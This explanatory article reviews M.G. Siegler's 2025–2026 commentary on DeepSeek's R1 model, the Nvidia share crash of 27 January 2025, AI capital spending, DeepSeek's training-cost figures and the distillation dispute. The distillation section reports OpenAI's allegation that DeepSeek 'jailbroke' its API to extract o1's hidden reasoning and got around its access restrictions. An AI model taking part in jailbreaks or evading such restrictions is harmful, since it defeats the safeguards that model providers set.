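# M.G. Siegler on DeepSeek and the January 2025 market shock

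## What DeepSeek released, how the market fell, and what Siegler wrote

M.G. Siegler is a technology writer and investor who publishes the newsletter Spyglass. In January and February 2025 he wrote a series of posts about DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company. DeepSeek had released a model named R1 on 20 January, and a week later investors sold off shares in many companies that make AI hardware or supply the power for it. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI runs on, lost almost $600 billion of market value on 27 January, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Siegler concluded within days that DeepSeek itself would matter less than the way people reacted to it, and he still held that view a year later.

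Siegler comes from Ohio and worked as a web developer before turning to writing. He blogged for the technology sites VentureBeat and TechCrunch from 2007, then was a partner at Google's venture capital arm, GV, from 2013 to 2024, according to the Wikipedia biography *M. G. Siegler*. The companies he backed there included Slack and Stripe, according to GV's profile of him, *M.G. Siegler*. He launched Spyglass in 2024, according to its companion newsletter, Afterthoughts. His launch post, *In From the Cold*, described a mix of short comments on other people's stories and longer analysis, written from London by "a writer who invests, rather than an investor who writes". The DeepSeek posts fit that description. They are quickly written opinion, with many film quotations and few numbers, so testing their claims mostly requires other people's evidence.

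### V3 and R1

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training means setting those numbers, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both take a lot of computing, and a change in the cost of either changes how many chips the industry needs.

DeepSeek was "born out of a hedge fund", as Siegler put it in *AI, Uh, Finds a Way*. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model. *DeepSeek-R1*, by the company's researchers Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives V3's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called "mixture of experts", saves computation because most of the model sits idle at each step. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer,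 Spillard and Martin, 2025), an early assessment from the Alan Turing Institute in London, traces the design to a 2020 Google translation system and concludes that V3's architecture was not a surprise. V3 drew attention because DeepSeek said that training it had cost about $5.6 million, a figure that some people doubted at once.

R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its makers train it to do so. DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic the model generated 16 answers. Software then checked them, comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a piece of code against test cases, and gave each answer a reward for being correct and for following the required format.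 The training method scored every answer against the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r_i is the reward for answer i and A_i is its "advantage". Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. This stage used no worked examples of good reasoning. Even so, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer as it began checking its own work.

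R1-Zero was also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. To make R1, Guo and colleagues first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on selected text. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME and 97.3% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. Its rating of 2029 on the programming contest site Codeforces put it ahead of about 96% of competitors. But R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and it was not much better than V3 on software engineering tasks.

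R1 was compared with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. Mercer and colleagues called the two models' performance comparable, but in their more detailed discussion they wrote that R1 "reportedly" scored on par with o1 on many reasoning and mathematics tests. That caution seems right, since the scores came from DeepSeek itself. Siegler hedged similarly on the morning of the crash, writing that "many say" R1 was at least comparable.

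DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone download the model, run it and build on it, whereas OpenAI kept o1's weights private. This makes R1 an open-weight model. People often call it "open source", but Mercer and colleagues point out that it falls short of that because DeepSeek did not release the training data. Siegler also says "open source", though he usually adds the correction himself. DeepSeek also released several smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI soon suggested that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission.

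### The market on 27 January 2025

American technology companies were then spending billions of dollars on capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets, in this case mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Nvidia's share price depended on the expectation that this spending would continue. Dan Romanoff, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *AI stock rout*, said investors worried that it might not be necessary if a small company could match o1 with fewer and older chips. That worry explains why such a odd range of companies fell, including electricity producers, which had become AI stocks too because data centres need so much power.

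The table combines Morningstar's closing figures with mid-afternoon figures from McKenna's (2025) Fortune report, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*.

| Company | Business | Change on the day | Measured at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | down nearly 17% | close |
| Broadcom | chips | down over 19% | mid-afternoon |
| TSMC | chip manufacturing | down over 15% | mid-afternoon |
| ASML | chip-making machines | down nearly 8% | mid-afternoon |
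| Oracle | data centres and software | down about 15% | mid-afternoon |
| Constellation Energy | electricity | down 20% | mid-afternoon |
| Vistra | electricity | down over 25% | mid-afternoon |
| Alphabet (Google) | search, cloud, AI models | down 4.2% | close |
| Microsoft | software, cloud | down 2.1% | close |
| Meta | social media, open-weight models | up 1.9% | close |
| Apple | phones and computers | up 3.3% | close |

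The damage was narrower than the headlines suggested. Morningstar's index of the whole US market closed only 1.45% down, and large, slower-growing companies with cheaper shares gained 1.69% on average. Siegler had guessed part of the pattern before trading began. In *AI, Uh, Finds a Way*, he reasoned that if DeepSeek upended the business, Meta would fare better than its rivals because it gave its models away and could cut its spending quickly, while Google and Microsoft planned to charge for AI. Meta rose and the other two fell, which matched the order he predicted, though one day's prices are weak evidence for a theory of the industry.

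Nvidia's loss was the largest any company had suffered in a single day, and "more than double the next closest drop", as Siegler noted in *Post-Explosion, Seeking the DeepSeek Fallout*. The previous record was therefore below $300 billion. A year later, Siegler (2026) wrote in *DeepSought* that the loss "remains the all-time record".

Later one-day losses have approached the record set on 27 January 2025, but none of those reported here reaches it. Nvidia lost $447 billion on 5 November 2026, according to *英伟达收跌9.3%，市值单日蒸发4470亿美元* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. Headlines from the same newspaper put a one-day loss at SpaceX in June 2026 at nearly $400 billion, and Alphabet's loss at the start of trading one day in late October at about $500 billion, though Alphabet's loss may have been different by the end of the day. On 20 November, after reports that US regulators were examining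 Nvidia's accounts, its shares fell 14.01%, which Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, called the steepest one-day fall since January 2025. Nvidia lost about $900 billion that week, the largest weekly loss on record for any company, as Phillips reported in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (2026). Phillips puts the week's fall at 23%, and these percentages imply a loss of roughly half a trillion dollars on the Friday alone.

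### The posts in order

Siegler wrote most of his DeepSeek commentary within about two weeks.

- On or just before 27 January 2025: in *Top of the App Store Pops*, Siegler explained why DeepSeek's first place in Apple's download chart meant less than it seemed to.
- 27 January 2025, before US markets opened: in *AI, Uh, Finds a Way*, Siegler asked whether R1 had made the technology giants' AI spending unnecessary, and answered that nobody could know yet.
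- 27 January 2025: Siegler discussed the news on the Big Technology podcast with its host, Alex Kantrowitz, who had got in touch after that post appeared.
- Later the same week: in *Post-Explosion, Seeking the DeepSeek Fallout*, Siegler offered the guess that DeepSeek would matter less than the reaction to it. Only the opening is free to read; the rest is for paying subscribers.
- The week of 4 February 2025: in *Earth to Lina Khan*, Siegler replied point by point to Khan (2025), in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, a New York Times article in which the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission blamed weak competition for America's vulnerability to DeepSeek.
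- About 10 February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris: in *What You DeepSeek Is Seeking You*, Siegler went through governments, investors and technology companies in turn and found each of them using DeepSeek to support what it already wanted.
- 27 January 2026: in *DeepSought*, Siegler looked back after a year and judged the episode "more of a hiccup".

He also wrote a members-only column in February 2025 on what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying in the wake of DeepSeek.

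The podcast needs some care as evidence of what Siegler thought, because the programme's description of it is much more confident than anything in the post he had published that morning. The description, in Big Technology Podcast's *Bonus* (2025), says the episode will explain why DeepSeek's ability to match OpenAI "at just 3-5% of the cost" could upend the economics of AI. In his own account of the conversation, which he gave a couple of days later and quoted again in *DeepSought*, Siegler highlights a passage about 34 minutes in, where he says the two of them began to discuss DeepSeek as a wake-up call to an industry that had locked itself into one way of making progress.

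### What first place in the App Store meant

Siegler's App Store post was his first about DeepSeek and the narrowest in the series. DeepSeek had launched its chatbot app on 10 January 2025, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told a committee of the US Congress (*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, 2025). By 27 January it was the top free iPhone app in the United States, with ChatGPT second. The night before, Siegler had remarked on several social networks that the top of the chart looked unusual, and so many people replied that he turned the remark into a post.

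Siegler explained that Apple computes the ranking with a secret formula, which he believed gives heavy weight to acceleration, meaning how fast the rate of downloads is rising. On that reading, an app that goes from 10,000 downloads a day to 200,000 within a week can rank above one that stays level at 300,000. So DeepSeek's position showed a sudden rush of interest, but it didn't mean DeepSeek was the most popular app. "Your mom probably isn't downloading it," he wrote, adding that she probably also hadn't downloaded Xiaohongshu, another Chinese app that had climbed to the top a week earlier.

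He can't prove this, since nobody outside Apple knows the formula, but one detail in his footnotes fits. Temu, a Chinese shopping app, topped Apple's list of the most downloaded apps of 2024. In late January it was in the top ten but below DeepSeek's app, which was little more than two weeks old.

DeepSeek also faced less competition than usual. Apple had removed all of ByteDance's apps from its American store because of the US ban on TikTok, which ByteDance owns. Siegler named TikTok and the video editor CapCut among the apps that normally fill the top of the chart, and he said their absence explained the rise of substitutes such as the short-video app ReelShort. It presumably helped DeepSeek a little too, though he didn't say so. He attributed DeepSeek's rise to real interest in AI, and he was pleased to see people trying new apps again after years of the same few at the top.

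John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted Siegler's post on the day of the crash and suspected that DeepSeek's reaching number one in the App Store had helped set off the selling. He had no trading data to support this, but the timing is consistent with it. V3 had been public for a month and R1 for a week, so investors learned little about the models themselves that Monday, while any of them could check the App Store ranking on a phone.

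In *DeepSought*, Siegler returned to the chart and found DeepSeek's app outside the top 500 in the United States, with ChatGPT back in first place. If the ranking follows acceleration, as he argued, the app's fall shows that Americans had stopped rushing to install it, but doesn't show how many of those who already had it were still using it.

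## What the shock meant for AI spending

Investors feared that capital spending on AI would be wasted, and the App Store ranking may help to explain when they became alarmed. Siegler had been writing about that risk for most of a year, and on the morning of 27 January 2025 he fitted DeepSeek into that argument.

### The infrastructure race

Siegler argued in *AI, Uh, Finds a Way* that a new technology sets off a rush to build its infrastructure, which becomes an arms race as many companies join in. None of them can know how much spending it will take to win, so they all keep raising their budgets "until something stops it". He accepted that this described a bubble and thought it a natural result of the companies' incentives. Those incentives were unusually strong in AI because the competitors were the richest companies in the world and the prize might be the most important technology in a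 long time.

Siegler compared AI spending to hammering a nail. Hitting a nail that is already in is pointless, but nobody can know beforehand which blow will be the last one needed. If a small company had matched the leaders with a fraction of their computing power, further spending might already have been pointless. Siegler asked whether it was, but left the question open.

This argument is hard to refute, since almost any end to the boom would count as the "something". It implies that the companies won't stop voluntarily, and Siegler's 2024 posts are more specific about who might stop them. He wrote *Is AI Spend the New Streaming Spend?* on a day when Meta's shares were down more than 15% before the market opened, despite what he considered great results. Meta had just raised the top of its 2024 capex forecast to $40 billion, after spending $28.1 billion the year before. Siegler attributed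 most of the fall to a weak revenue forecast and some of it to the spending.

Siegler compared AI spending to spending on video streaming. During the pandemic, investors rewarded entertainment companies for spending heavily on streaming, then punished them for it a few quarters later. He expected investors to punish technology companies too if AI didn't start to earn enough. Still, he didn't think the companies were foolish to spend, writing, "You can't afford not to spend right now, quite literally."

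Later in 2024 he applied similar reasoning to start-ups. In *Almost All A.I. Investments are Going to Zero*, Siegler wrote that investors were sure AI would change the world and had almost no idea how to invest in it, but were investing anyway because that was their job. He said the title was not a judgement on the technology. The next day, in *Lowering the Boom on the New Boom Times*, he explained why this behaviour made sense for each investor. A venture capitalist can lose only the money put into a bad deal, but a good deal might return a thousand times the investment, so missing the best deal is worse than backing many poor ones.

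Much of that money went on computing. Siegler quoted an accounting firm's analysis of 125 AI start-ups, which found that computing made up 22% of their expenses, compared with 10% at other software companies. The start-ups' funding therefore flowed on to the cloud companies, the model developers and Nvidia, and he warned that a slowdown in any part of this cycle would affect the whole stock market. The selling on 27 January was roughly as broad as he had described, extending from chip designers to electricity producers.

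### Which companies had most to lose

Siegler then asked what would happen to each large company if DeepSeek really had shown that the spending was unnecessary.

Siegler expected Meta to suffer less than Google and Microsoft, even though it was spending tens of billions of dollars on the kind of open-weight model that DeepSeek had apparently made for very little. All three could cut their budgets, but that would not save Google's and Microsoft's plans to charge for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been advertising the company's roughly $80 billion of spending under way that year, a figure Siegler thought might become an "albatross". He considered Nadella lucky, or perhaps prescient, to have let Oracle and others take on Stargate, OpenAI's newly announced plan to spend up to $500 billion on infrastructure. OpenAI also sold access to its models, but Siegler thought its brand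 and product would give it some protection.

Siegler saw two possible outcomes for Nvidia, "either catastrophic or ultimately okay". Its revenue growth was already slowing, and its share price might collapse if all its big customers cut their orders at once. But if cheaper AI spread more widely, Nvidia would keep supplying the chips, though each customer would spend less.

Later usage figures suggest that sellers of closed models faced competition but not a shrinking market. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to many different models. The share of traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23% between January 2025 and July 2026. Their weekly traffic still grew almost fortyfold,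 because total traffic grew much faster. Switching models is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so closed models may have lost less share elsewhere.

Siegler still expected the tech giants to keep building, at least at first, while they tried to reproduce what DeepSeek had done. They had already committed much of the money, and DeepSeek might turn out to be "just a blip on the radar". If a company slowed down and DeepSeek's methods then failed at a larger scale, it would have lost ground for nothing. This is close to his reasoning about venture capitalists. Overspending would waste money, but underspending might lose a company its place in the industry.

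### The Jevons paradox

By that Monday morning, technology executives and investors were arguing that cheaper AI would lead to more use of AI and more demand for chips. This argument relies on the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and so led people to burn more coal in total. Whether the paradox holds depends on how much use grows when the price falls.

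Suppose a company buys 100 units of AI work at $1 each, and the price then falls 90%, to 10 cents. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Siegler.

| Growth in use | Units bought | Total spending | Compared with the original $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 500 | $50 | half |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | $100 | the same |
| 20-fold | 2,000 | $200 | double |

In this example, spending rises only if usage grows more than 10-fold. The price gap between R1 and its main American rival, OpenAI's o1, was larger. According to Taboga, DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, an early version of o1. A customer who switched from o1-preview to R1 would have had to use about 27 times as many tokens to spend as much as before.

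Economists measure this response as price elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities for language models at just above 1 and concluded that the scope for Jevons effects was limited. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 90% price cut would raise use about 12.6-fold and spending by about a quarter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that overall demand did not respond much to price, although a few very cheap and fast models attracted so many new tasks that total use rose. Short-run estimates like these can miss uses that take years to develop, and those uses matter most for a data centre meant to last for decades.

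Siegler thought the Jevons argument was "undoubtedly true" at the highest level but that "the details matter". His reservations were sound. A rise in total consumption doesn't protect any particular company, and Microsoft might have bought too much too early. Chips and servers also lose value, and equipment chosen for training might not be the best for inference, which was becoming a larger share of the work. In earlier booms the infrastructure eventually proved useful, but the companies that paid for it usually did badly. He was also suspicious of how quickly everyone had found the same argument, and two weeks later he called it "spin".

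Later growth in AI use and chip sales fits the paradox but does not prove it. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter went from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice". But the paradox requires that lower prices cause the extra consumption, and an arms race would also have increased chip sales. Taboga himself says that traffic also grew because reasoning models and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use more tokens for each task.

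### From a possible turning point to a change of mentality

Siegler moved quickly from asking whether DeepSeek had ended the race to playing down its direct effects. In the members' post later that week, which he partly reprinted in *DeepSought*, he said it "doesn't really matter" if DeepSeek was exaggerating how little money and computing it had used. The reaction had shown that "there's room here to think differently" about building AI. His argument therefore no longer depended on DeepSeek's figures, which made it safer but also harder to test, since almost any later improvement in efficiency could count as a result of thinking differently.

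Siegler had more evidence by about 10 February, when he wrote in *What You DeepSeek Is Seeking You* that capital spending "continues unabated" and that the companies showed no wish to cut it even where they could. He named Microsoft as the possible exception, since it had already been resisting OpenAI's demands for computing power before R1 appeared. Apple, which spent far less on AI, could now present that as prudence, and Google could point out that its own models were more efficient than R1. Siegler asked whether much had changed in two weeks and answered "Not really!", though he saw "a mentality shift" and wasn't sure how much it would change in the long run.

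Siegler was narrowing his view more than reversing it, because his first post had already raised the possibility of a "blip". He now compared DeepSeek to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, arguing that America had already been close to reaching space and Sputnik only made it hurry. Although he did not say so, the comparison implies that DeepSeek should have made American companies spend more on AI, since Sputnik led the United States to spend much more on space.

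### Whether DeepSeek caused the crash

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall in Nvidia's shares. In *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*, he pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so its success was not obviously bad news for Nvidia. He found it even harder to explain why investors would have waited a week after R1's release to react. Lee said he couldn't prove it, but he thought it more likely that someone had tipped off traders about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures Nvidia's products. Trump announced the plan later on 27 January, and neither company's shares fell sharply again afterwards, as one would expect if traders already knew.

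Both of his puzzles have answers. A reader replied under the post that DeepSeek had used a limited number of older Nvidia chips, which made the newest ones look overpriced. On the delay, Taboga finds that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after the first figures on the app's popularity and the first outside analyses had circulated.

The tariff theory also does a poor job of explaining which shares fell. The biggest loser in the S&P 500 was the power producer Vistra, down 28.3%, according to the Milwaukee Independent. A tariff might slow the building of data centres, but it is hard to see why it would hurt an electricity company more than the chip companies. Doubt about how much power AI would need explains Vistra's fall much better, and NBC Los Angeles's market report gave that explanation. Apple's rise that day also counts against Lee's theory, since TSMC makes the main chips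 in Apple's phones.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, gives some further evidence. The Chinese model was close to the best American ones in both ability and price. Taboga reports that Nvidia fell 4.6% over the following days, while two Chinese rivals of Moonshot, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. So when a strong Chinese model came without a claim of very low costs, competing developers lost more than chip companies. Taboga treats the comparison as descriptive because chip shares were already falling for other reasons and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating. On balance, DeepSeek looks like the main cause of the January crash, though traders may also have heard about the tariffs.

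Siegler took the market's fall as a sign that investors doubted the industry's approach, and he ended *DeepSought* with the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that there had been "a massive overreaction in the West". If Lee were right that tariffs caused the fall, it would be neither a sign of that doubt nor an overreaction to DeepSeek. Siegler's argument about the infrastructure race would be unaffected, since he had made it long before. Most of his point about the wake-up call would also stand, because executives responded to what they believed had happened, and Lee agreed that nearly everyone blamed DeepSeek.

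### Nvidia's recovery and the response to V4

A year after the crash, Siegler wrote that Nvidia's shares had "largely bounced back" within a couple of weeks, stayed depressed until the summer, and then risen until the company was worth $5 trillion. He called the fall "simply a buying opportunity". His summary treats two separate declines as one. Nvidia had mostly recovered by February, then fell along with much of the American market in early April 2025, when Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. DeepSeek therefore did not cause the April low. Nvidia also reached $5 trillion later than his sentence suggests, in late October 2025.

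He was right about the buying opportunity when he wrote, but that judgment depends heavily on the date and looks less certain now. Nvidia was worth about $2.9 trillion after the crash and, going by the figures for its record weekly loss in November 2026, roughly $3 trillion at the end of that week. Someone who bought on the evening of the crash and held on would have gained little by then. The immediate trigger for the November fall was the reports about Nvidia's accounts, so it doesn't revive the fear of January 2025.

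DeepSeek released its next flagship model, V4, on 24 April 2026. Nvidia's shares rose 4.32% that day to a record close of $208.27 (Financial News, *Nvidia Hits Record High Again, Reclaims $5 Trillion Market Cap*, 2026). The chip maker Intel had just published unexpectedly good results, and its shares gained 23.6%. *Intel's blowout quarter just sparked its best day since 1987* (Choe, 2026) credits Intel with leading the market up and does not mention DeepSeek. Weijin (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, contrasted Nvidia's rise with its 17% fall after R1 as a sign that Wall Street no longer cared, but V4 did not cause the rise.

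The analysts in a Reuters report carried by the Deccan Herald thought investors had got used to cheap Chinese models. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said share prices now allowed for new competitors. This is good evidence for Siegler's claim that the shock was mostly about mentality, because investors can be surprised that way only once. The evidence would be stronger if the report had come later than the Monday after the release, because the market took a week to react to R1.

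### Capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026

The four biggest spenders did not slow down. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent just over $200 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025, according to Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*. They then raised their plans for 2026 as the year went on, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, records:

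| Company | 2026 capex plan in January | 2026 capex plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

The October plans add up to $720–740 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks spending will likely reach a trillion dollars in 2027. Meta, which Siegler thought could cut back most easily, planned to spend more than three times the $40 billion that had alarmed investors in 2024. Apple's spending stayed flat. In *CapEx, Clauses, & Compute*, a post from spring 2026, Siegler called this an interesting but "insanely risky" bet. He also wrote that Stargate had basically not happened as announced, since OpenAI now preferred to let its partners own the data centres.

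Investors did become less patient, as Siegler's streaming comparison had suggested they would. In July 2026, Google raised its spending forecast past $200 billion and its shares fell. Meta's shares also fell, though it raised only the bottom of its range, by $5 billion. Microsoft forecast $175 billion, $15 billion less than before, and its shares rose over 8% in late trading. In *The CapEx Two-Step*, Siegler credited Microsoft's rise mainly to the growth of its cloud business and partly to the lower forecast. According to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026), the old understanding that investors would accept heavy AI spending as long as revenue grew was "suddenly breaking down". This took about two years, longer than the few quarters Siegler had guessed, and the pressure came from the amount companies were spending, not from a cheap model.

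So Siegler was right that DeepSeek would not stop the spending. But if, as he argues, companies spend because they are afraid of falling behind, their spending is evidence of that fear, and only weak evidence of future profits. In *When the Chips Are Down*, the economist Paul Krugman set out two conditions for the spending to pay off: AI has to deliver large economic gains, and the companies that spent first have to keep a large share of them. Cheaper Chinese models threaten the second condition even if the first holds.

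The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 support both sides. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses were growing fast, and that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. But the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. Fitzgerald notes that free cash flow was negative for the quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so pulling back was far harder than when Siegler described the difficulty in January 2025.

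## Cost claims, distillation and open models

The technology giants kept spending regardless of what DeepSeek had actually paid to train its models. That amount still matters for judging what DeepSeek achieved, and Siegler changed his mind about it twice in two weeks.

### The $5.6 million figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the figure by multiplying GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The chip was the H800, which Nvidia adapted from its H100 to comply with US export rules. Each trillion tokens of training text took 180,000 GPU hours, so DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million hours, or 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. Two short later stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU hours.

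Training R1 added to this cost. DeepSeek left the additional cost out of its January 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, and published it that September in the revised version in *Nature*. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
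| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final training stage | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5.870 million** |

These totals cover only the final runs. The V3 report says its figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek first tested R1's training method on a smaller model, using older chips, and the table omits those hours. The totals also exclude salaries and the cost of buying the hardware.

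The figure looks right within those limits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training costs to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, roughly 10% below DeepSeek's count. The $2 price is an assumption, but doubling it would still put V3's total at just $11 million. OpenAI later used a similar amount of computing to train gpt-oss, a 120-billion-parameter model, which *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists at 2.1 million H100 hours.

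DeepSeek's total spending was far higher than the $6 million quoted as the cost of V3. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. It put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. It compared quoting the $6 million figure to quoting one part on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. Not all of the server spending went into AI research, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, which used some of them for trading.

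### Siegler's three positions on cost

On the morning of 27 January, Siegler took the low figure largely at face value. He wrote that DeepSeek had built its model for something "a lot closer to $0 than to where Meta's spend is heading". That is true even of the $1.6 billion estimate, since Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars. But he was comparing the cost of one model with Meta's company-wide data-centre budget.

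A fairer comparison is between two training runs. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. That is 11 times V3's total, a large gap but much smaller than the one between $6 million and tens of billions of dollars. V3's mixture-of-experts design probably explains much of it, since Llama used about 11 times as many parameters for each token.

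Later that week Siegler acknowledged that DeepSeek might be "embellishing" its figures, but by then he cared more about the reaction. In his reply to Khan in early February, he wrote that it was still unclear how much DeepSeek had spent and whether it had obtained its chips legally. About 10 February he wrote, "Certainly, their cost claims were overblown".

This was unfair to DeepSeek, which had stated the exclusions directly after the figure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a similar complaint, quoted on the technology blog mjtsai (2025), calling the figure "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final round of training. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only that round. Most of the exaggeration came from people who repeated the number as the full cost of DeepSeek's AI.

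Siegler's second position holds up better, though only in part. It depends on DeepSeek's reported GPU hours being roughly right, which they seem to be. If DeepSeek had secretly used ten times as many, V3 would have needed about as much computing as Llama and given nobody a reason to think differently about building AI. The missing research costs weaken the argument less, because Meta's count leaves them out too.

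Doubts about DeepSeek's cost claims weaken other people's conclusions more than Siegler's. He reported in February that start-ups and investors thought DeepSeek was "the best news ever", since they could now compete without huge bills. A start-up can download R1 or copy its published methods cheaply. But it can't become another DeepSeek for $6 million if doing so takes more than $500 million of hardware, the minimum that Patel and colleagues were confident of.

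Siegler also wrote in February that DeepSeek had "just continued the progress that was already happening". Patel and colleagues agreed, citing estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3 should have cut the computing needed by a little under half, but V3 used about 90% less than Llama 3.1. Either V3 was well ahead of the trend or Llama was behind it. Determining which would require comparing V3's GPU hours with those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models of the time.

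### Copying a model through its paid interface

Distillation may also explain why R1 was cheap. If DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, OpenAI had already paid for part of the work.

Nobody outside OpenAI can download its closed models, but customers can use them through an API, a connection that lets their software send questions and receive answers for a fee. A developer who wants to copy a skill writes many prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the remaining text. The developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a small example from 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. This gave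 them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the open model Olmo, explains that APIs don't reveal enough for distillation in its original, technical sense. In that kind of distillation, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next words. OpenAI also hid o1's intermediate reasoning from customers. According to Lambert, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining that reasoning by "jailbreaking" the API, which means tricking a model into breaking its own restrictions.

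### The allegation and DeepSeek's reply

The accusation that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models became public two days after the crash. In *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, Nolan (2025) reported that David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, had said OpenAI had evidence of it. Siegler wrote that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, was suggesting the same thing. According to Just Security, OpenAI repeated the charge in February 2026, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

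DeepSeek replied in the revised R1 paper that V3's base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not included such text on purpose. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure, but he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

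DeepSeek's reply covers only the base model's data and R1's reasoning examples, not everything the company used in between, and DeepSeek did not publish the data. Both sides could be telling the truth, since DeepSeek's staff may have collected OpenAI's outputs even if R1's reasoning came mainly from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero is the best evidence for DeepSeek's side, because it learned without any worked examples to copy.

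### How much distillation helps

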